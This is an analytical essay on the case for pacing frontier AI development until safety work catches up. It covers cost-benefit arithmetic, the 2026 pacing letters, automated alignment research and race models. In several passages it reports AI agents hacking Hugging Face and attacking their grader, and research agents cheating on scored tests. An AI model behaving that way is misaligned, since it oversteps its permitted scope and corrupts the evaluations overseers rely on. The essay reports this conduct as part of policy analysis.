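If laws arrive late and companies won't promise to stop, capability can keep growing without adequate safeguards. Many people conclude that developers should slow down. Few of them spell out the whole argument, but it needs at least four premises:

1. Some failures of advanced AI would be irreversible.
2. Preventing them takes work that needs calendar time.
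3. At the present pace, developers will build systems capable of such failures before anyone finishes that work.
4. The benefits of speed are worth less than the risk that waiting would remove.
5. Therefore, capability should advance no faster than safety allows.

The argument also assumes that somebody can slow AI down without making matters worse, for instance by handing the lead to China or to a careless company.

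### What the premises rest on

Engineers made cars and aircraft safer by studying crashes, but an AI failure could be irreversible. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "the futility of the trial-and-error approach" among the features of disasters that would end or permanently cripple civilisation. No AI failure so far has come close to that scale. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company contained the intrusion by itself. The evidence that AI could fail irreversibly is therefore indirect, and direct evidence would come too late to act on.

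There is better evidence that safety work needs calendar time. UK AISI took about two months to make most of its cybersecurity tests safe enough to resume, and METR spent eleven weeks examining one question at one company. AI may shorten some of this work. Carlsmith expects automated alignment research to help a lot, but argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe.

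Whether the safety work will be finished in time depends on how much is left, which nobody knows. Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would reject both positions, because the work would then be done in time anyway.

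Comparing benefits and risks is partly a value judgement. Researchers could in principle find out how many lives faster progress would save and how much danger a year of safety work would remove. But they cannot determine by experiment how much the lives of unborn people should count, or how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. The conclusion also involves a value judgement, because what safety "allows" depends on how much risk is acceptable.

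### Which technology comes first

Bostrom's 2002 paper contains an early version of this argument. He doubted that any ban on a commercially valuable technology could be fully enforced. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. But people can influence the speed and order in which technologies develop. Bostrom called this approach differential technological development, meaning "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For example, vaccines and antiviral drugs should come before new biological weapons.

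The order matters because people are exposed to a danger until they have protection from it:

years of exposure = arrival of the safeguard − arrival of the danger

If a dangerous ability is two years away and the safeguard against it is three years away, people are unprotected for a year. Bringing the safeguard forward by six months and delaying the ability by six months removes that gap, and people still get both technologies. In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg argues that if people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, they could have prevented the massive epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

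Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest that governments and funders delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and bring forward those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include safety technologies, which change the dangerous technology itself, as well as defences and safer substitutes. They use climate policy, which has brought forward low-emission energy, as a model. In AI, alignment training is a safety technology, and software that repairs security holes is a defence. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins could be a substitute for a general agent that can also plan experiments.

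The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Foresight is difficult in AI because a single training method can make a model both safer and more capable.

Sandberg's review of past bans suggests when delay is realistic. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap to copy and many parties have strong reasons to get it. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and failed, largely because code is portable. A 1995 agreement against blinding laser weapons has mostly held, and few armies seem to want them. AI has features of both groups. The largest training runs need enormous data centres,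 but demand for AI is also enormous, and anyone can copy an open-weight model.

In 2002, Bostrom did not include advanced AI among the technologies to delay. He thought that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it could help with other dangers, while its own dangers were ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". Differential development therefore supports slowing AI only if the extra time reduces the danger AI poses when it arrives by more than the other dangers grow in the meantime.

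### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and they wanted governments to step in if the labs refused. None of the leading developers paused training.

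Amodei writes that the idea of slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models in 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong.

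He is probably right about much of the research. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed all later models by six months too, so researchers would have had no more time with today's models before the next ones. But the explanation leaves out laws and institutions, which people can develop without a capable model to experiment on. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act in 2023. With a six-month pause, its officials could have started enforcing the law when models were six months less advanced.

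By June 2026, Anthropic wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", Semafor reported. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Unlike the 2023 signatories, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

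This modest request attracted many senior people, but only a small share of the staff. An early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* found these numbers:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees listed on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Signatories had different reasons. A Google DeepMind researcher wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic institutions rather than individual labs to decide the pace. Another OpenAI employee signed while promising to fight any permanent pause.

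Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, found the statement too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if its engineers were that divided. He also doubted that the "security measures" and "oversight" in the statement could restrain a system that improves itself. If Soares is right, an option to gain time helps little unless people use it to avoid building such a system at all.

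In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to pace development together until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. Nobody can currently measure safety well enough to show this, so companies that took the request literally would have to keep development slow until better measurements existed.

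Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. One of his two reasons for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build the next generation. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports his claim about speed, at least for his own company.

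Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents had worked together as a devoted group, attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). This is not a measured forecast, and it assumes that alignment will not improve in the meantime.

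Under pacing, as Amodei defines it, companies would take the time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Training and technical progress would not halt. He proposes that Anthropic and other companies first admit these evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

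### When a year's delay is worth its cost

Let r be the amount by which a year's delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe, V the value that the catastrophe would destroy, and B the benefit that people lose by waiting. The delay is worth its cost if

r × V > B, or r > B / V

B is easy to misjudge. Suppose advanced AI would save 2 million lives in its first year, 5 million in its second and 10 million in every year after that. A one-year delay would change the lives saved over the first four years from 2, 5, 10 and 10 million to 0, 2, 5 and 10 million. The yearly losses would be 2, 3, 5 and 0 million, or 10 million in total. Delaying all the benefits by a year loses one year of the full benefit, however slowly they build up.

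The table shows how large r must be for a year's delay to break even. One column assumes that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, and the other assumes 60 million, about the number of people who die each year from all causes. Future generations are counted at today's rate of about 130 million births a year.

| Lives the catastrophe would cost | If AI saves 10 million lives a year | If AI saves 60 million lives a year |
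|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of people alive (80 million) | 1 in 8 | 3 in 4 |
| Everyone alive (8 billion) | 1 in 800 | 1 in 133 |
| Everyone alive and 1,000 years of births (138 billion) | 1 in 13,800 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Everyone alive and a million years of births (130 trillion) | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 2.2 million |

Someone might think that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and that a year of safety work would cut this to 9.5 percent. If only people alive today count, delaying AI by a year for that work is worthwhile if AI would save 10 million lives a year, but not if it would save 60 million. If the next thousand years of births also count, the delay is worthwhile in both cases. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore still disagree about whether to wait, if only one of them counts future people.

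Disasters that the world can recover from rarely justify delaying AI development. Amodei imagines a botnet that he thinks could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the attack did $500 billion in damage and a year's delay cost $1 trillion, a little under 1 percent of annual world output, the delay would cost more than it saved even if it was certain to prevent the attack. The argument therefore rests mostly on failures that are both enormous and permanent.

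Bostrom's paper offers a rule for people who give future generations great weight, which he calls "maxipok": maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Under this rule B hardly matters. But the rule doesn't always favour delay, because r is a net figure:

r = AI risk removed by waiting − other risks added by waiting

If a year's delay removes 0.5 percentage points of AI risk but leaves the world exposed to 0.1 points of risk from pandemics and wars that AI could have prevented, r, the net reduction in risk, is 0.4 points. If the delay removes only 0.05 points of AI risk, r is negative, and the case for speed gets stronger the more someone cares about future people.

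The calculation also treats each year as separate. If Lifland is right that the work will take many years, the first year of waiting may achieve little unless more years follow. If researchers instead find the easiest fixes first, r shrinks each year, and waiting stops being worthwhile once the next year's r falls below B / V. The formula helps identify what people disagree about, but it can't settle the disagreement because nobody has measured r.

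### Objection: delay costs lives and prosperity

Amodei raises this objection to his own view. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years after his death. History also seems to favour speed. In a later paper, Bostrom pictures inventions as balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, and he calls their overall effect on human life overwhelmingly positive.

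Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A long run of white balls, or beneficial technologies, can't rule out a black one. The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be around to study a history in which one invention had killed everyone.

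A one-year slowdown at the frontier would also lose less than a year of AI's full benefits, because people would keep today's models and go on finding new uses for them. New drugs would still need clinical trials, so a model that arrived a year later might delay a cure by less than a year. But some patients would probably die who would otherwise have lived. Supporters of a slowdown have to argue that the gain in safety would justify these losses.

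Investors also have a lot to lose. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that about 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A crash would hurt savers, but the data centres and models would remain, so the loss to society as a whole would be smaller than the fall in share prices.

### Objection: adoption is slow enough for society to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, even if its methods improve quickly. Companies must turn new methods into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must rearrange their work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. In risky fields such as medicine, rules and caution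 slow adoption further. They argue that society therefore has time to learn from small failures, and that governments should build resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, instead of restricting development.

If they are right, safety has to keep up with the use of AI rather than with the latest model. This is a strong reply to fears about AI in hospitals, courts and offices, but a weaker one to dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. A criminal can also use a model to attack a hospital that hasn't adopted AI.

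The companies that build AI are also adopting it very quickly. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. This kind of adoption matters most for recursive self-improvement, and it can happen inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

Slow adoption also undercuts the previous objection. If a hospital would need ten years to make good use of a new model, getting the model a year later does its patients little harm in the meantime. Someone who argues that society has plenty of time because adoption is slow can't also claim that each month of delay at the frontier causes huge numbers of deaths.

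### Objection: the companies want regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November plan for legislation an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He wrote that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. EconoTimes reported that he also objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of the leading models' compute. In September he had accused AI companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

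Fixed costs do favour large companies. A $5 million audit would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small firms from the heaviest duties, as California did in SB 53. But exemptions reduce safety. VandeHei and Allen note that small models can be risky too, especially if people can download and change them.

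A cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP would spare most start-ups that train their own models. A run of that size takes about 7.2 million H100-hours, which would cost about $22 million at $3 an hour. Sacks's objection is stronger if the law also counts the compute used to train a large model that a small company customises.

The charge of capture is about motives, but a company can profit from a warning that is true. The programmer Robert O'Callahan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, believes that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he suspects that some critics look for hidden motives because the alternative is disturbing. Sincere people can still be wrong, so motives matter less for judging whether a warning is true than for deciding who should write the rules and whose unpublished evidence to trust.

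Like Sacks, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf distrusts the companies, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, so he doesn't want the industry to police itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In a newsletter about the article, Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November plan partly answers this criticism, because it would let the government block training as well as releases. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

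Sacks, who prefers product liability, told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Liability gives a company a reason to prevent accidents that victims can sue over and that it can afford to pay for. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so a disaster ten times larger than its assets costs its owners no more than one that just bankrupts it, and nobody can sue if everyone is dead. Liability is therefore weakest against irreversible failures, which are the main reason for putting safety before speed.

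## The argument that safety and capability work support each other

Putting safety before speed makes sense only if developers can slow capability work without slowing safety work as much. Some company leaders doubt this is possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and Anthropic said the need to study such models was a major reason it exists. If each kind of work depends on the other, slowing capability work could also delay safeguards.

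### Complements and substitutes

Two activities are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable or productive. They are substitutes if more of one makes the other less so, like two spam filters that catch the same messages. Suppose a company can improve its coding agent, its safeguards or both, and expects these yearly profits:

| | Old safeguards | Better safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | $10 million | $12 million |
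| New agent | $15 million | $30 million |

Better safeguards add $2 million to the profits from the old agent, which does minor jobs, but $15 million to the profits from the new agent, because customers will then trust it with important work. Safeguards and capability are therefore complements for this company.

But on the same figures, better safeguards also give the company a stronger reason to release the new agent, because the release adds $18 million with them and $5 million with the old ones. A more powerful agent doing more important work also needs more protection, so both S and N in the coverage ratio go up. If safety and capability work are complements, each encourages the other, but either could still grow faster.

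Safety and capability teams can benefit from each other's results and still compete for the same budget. For example, a chip running a safety experiment can't run a capability experiment at the same time.

### Capable models to study

Some failures appear only in capable models. A model too weak to recognise a test can't behave differently when it is being tested. A remedy that works on a weak model may also fail on a strong one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a training method that worked extremely well on two small open-weight models. When the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement, though this was a single early trial with simple scoring. Amodei relied on the same idea when he remarked that studying the models of 2023 would have taught researchers little about today's.

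Other safety research can be done on small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) sought remedies for ten kinds of misbehaviour using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each of which took about half an hour to train on one chip. The remedies also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the largest had 14 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show whether they would work on a leading model.

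Where researchers do need a leading model, they need access to it and time to study it. Suppose they take nine months to find out how a new model fails and to fix the problems. If developers release a model every six months, the next one will have been in use for three months by the time the researchers finish. If developers release one every twelve months, the researchers will finish three months before the next release. The need for capable models is therefore a reason to let more people study the existing ones, not a reason to build the next one sooner.

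Somebody still has to build the models, and a careful company that stops building them must rely on its rivals for access. Outsiders' experience so far isn't encouraging, since Anthropic redacted a lot of evidence from METR's assessment and independent researchers have few chips. This is a fair reason to want a careful company to stay near the frontier, though not necessarily to be first.

### Training from human feedback

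Companies adopt a safety method readily if it also improves their products. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers developed to train AI towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2017 Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 of these comparisons.

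For a language model, people compare two answers to the same request. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until it produces answers that score highly.

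OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used a similar method. The training improved safety by making models better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests. It also turned a program that continues text into a product people wanted, and the rush to buy AI chips followed within months.

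OpenAI or a competitor might have found such a method anyway, since anyone selling a chatbot needs it to follow instructions. In that case, the safety researchers who worked on it brought the boom forward by a year or two at most, though this can't be tested.

The commercial motive also applies only to failures that customers notice and dislike. Users will complain about a rude or useless answer, but few will complain about flattery, and nobody can complain about an agent that would misbehave only in a situation that hasn't yet occurred. The market therefore funds safety work that also makes products more useful, and the rest depends on conscience, law or charity.

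### What "Safetywashing" measured

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this overlap. The title is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was.

They first gave each model a general capability score. They collected its results on twelve benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the weights *w* that spread the models as widely as possible along a single scale:

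capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each *z* is a rescaled result. Among 26 chat models, this one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation across all twelve benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark, a higher safety score means safer behaviour.

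| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
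| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding prejudice when a question has no clear answer | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table tracked capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests do. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

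Such a test still has some value, because a patient who asks for medical advice is better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason for the improvement. In this respect, the results support the claim that improving capability also improves safety to some extent. But the benefit was mostly in factual accuracy. The more capable models did worse on the two tests of ethical behaviour, and they were especially likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

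Training for conversation also made models worse at judging how likely their own answers were to be right. Chat models had a calibration error 11.5 percent higher on average than the untuned models. How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy depends on the measure. Among chat models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20 percent.

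These models dated from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation across models can't show what caused a model's behaviour. Later results still fit the general picture. In UK AISI's December 2025 comparison, capability accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 30 percent, which Ren and colleagues would count as low.

Chen and colleagues tested the separation more directly by changing a model's safety and measuring the effect on its capability. They rejected any remedy that significantly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They still found remedies for all ten kinds of misbehaviour, so researchers can improve these parts of safety without waiting for a more capable model. However, they checked only for losses, so a remedy that also made the model more capable would have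 passed.

### AI that does safety research

If AI can do safety research, advances in capability could also improve safety. The basic reason to try this, according to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment tested this on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves despite its poor teacher:

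performance gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97 percent. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Their best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics but only 47 percent in programming, and their second-best made programming performance worse.

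Some of the agents tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. It also stressed that the problem it chose has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

Four months later Chen and colleagues turned agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 loose on more practical problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it and received a score, then tried again. The score was the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that the method had covered:

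share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 40 to 70 percent good behaviour would close half the distance to 100 percent. Averaged over several benchmarks, the agents' best methods closed between 26 percent of the distance (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking). On all ten problems, these methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

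For seven of the problems, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents surpassed the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test about 150 methods per problem, while the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a result. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

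In a test closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of its more than 50 approaches used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, while Anthropic's full training has to cover much more than ten problems. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

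They found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Agents behaved similarly in Owen and Bye's test of capability research. None of the cheating made it into the reported results, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Why capability research may gain more

These results show that AI can speed up some safety research. Whether safety catches up depends on how much the same AI speeds up capability research:

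new ratio = old ratio × (speed-up of safety work / speed-up of capability work)

The ratio of safety progress to capability progress improves only if AI speeds up safety work more than capability work. If AI makes safety work three times as fast and capability work six times as fast, the ratio halves even though safety work has sped up. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The company's safety progress would also have had to double to keep the ratio steady.

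AI agents do best where a computer can score the result, because they can try hundreds of ideas and keep the winner. Developers can also use such tasks to train the agents. Suppose that 90 percent of the work in capability research consists of tasks like these, but only half of the work in safety research does, and that AI makes these tasks ten times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, then

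overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Capability research would become 5.3 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times as fast, so each new model would have about a third as much safety research behind it as before. The 90 and 50 percent shares are invented, but several researchers expect a difference in this direction.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why alignment results are harder to test than capability results. In capability research, developers train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. They have to judge from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Experts may disagree about what that evidence means, and may misjudge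 it without noticing.

Automated safety research could be misleading even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Developers train AI research agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. The agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test as "scheming_test.py", a file name that reveals the test to the model being tested.

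Combining many results adds another problem. Suppose five different tests would each miss a scheming model 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. If all five share the same flaw, the chance is 1 in 5. Copies of one AI model have the same training and tend to share blind spots, so a thousand studies by them could be worth much less than a thousand studies by different people. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. With a dangerous model, the first sign of the error could be the catastrophe.

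In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) likewise suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. But they found little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams. They want companies to find out by surveying both groups, testing AI on both kinds of research or running randomised trials. The surveys would be cheap, but researchers have badly misjudged their own productivity before.

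The difference in how much AI speeds up safety and capability research may be smaller, or may even favour safety. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher reports that AI agents became far more useful over six months, even for fairly conceptual work, and expects most safety research to gain more than that because it is more experimental. Safety research also usually needs less compute, so chip supply may limit it less than capability research, and cheap AI labour could help it more.

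Agents' weakness at open-ended work holds back both safety and capability research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found preliminary evidence, from two case studies, that agents can't yet do this kind of research on their own. It notes that faster AI development may not depend on open-ended research skills. If developers can make AI much more capable by improving measurable results, while safety work depends on judgement, the same weakness would hold back safety more.

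Researchers can narrow the gap between safety and capability by turning vague safety problems into measurable ones, although failures that nobody has discovered yet have no benchmark. Anthropic concluded from its April experiment that the main bottleneck is shifting from having ideas to designing good evaluations. Chen and colleagues warn that evaluation will get harder because some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and each test of a remedy would then take days too. They expect that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

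### The race to the top

Amodei argues that building powerful models gives Anthropic influence as well as research opportunities. In his idea of a "race to the top," a company can show that careful practices are possible and use competition to spread them. It can publish safety methods for others to copy, attract staff who care about safety, and tell the public more about the risks.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes how the race to the top works in hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

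He also admits to a tension in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission.

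Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, the world would still be in danger even with every company matching those practices, and the danger would come sooner. He also argues from Amodei's footnote that a company has less need to be first if it can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place.

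The history of safety frameworks offers some support to both men. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in publishing one, but all three later weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Competition encouraged companies to publish frameworks, which helps them recruit and demands little of them, but it did not preserve the pledges, which could have made a company fall behind its rivals.

### Racing to the precipice

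Economists and political scientists use simple mathematical models to study how competition affects safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

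c − s

wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when it is 1.

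Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

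with *s* never higher than 1. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then decides the race and skimping on precautions gains a team little.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if teams know their own capability or everybody's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
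|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the race is more dangerous when teams know about their own or each other's capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to compete, and a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues do not conclude that secrecy is always best, since it can also undermine the trust that teams need to reach agreements.

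The model has no separate variable for better safety methods, but it suggests that a method that hardly slows a team down would act much like a larger μ, because skipping it would bring little advantage. With two teams that know nothing and an enmity of 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of disaster from 50 percent to zero. Teams would still be tempted to skip a thorough but slow method.

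### When better safety makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines what happens when a dangerous technology becomes safer. It models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may advance one level between periods. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

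Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner of the race loses nothing and the loser loses *e*, the enmity, which is less than 1. Both states would therefore rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, but each may accept some risk of disaster to avoid losing.

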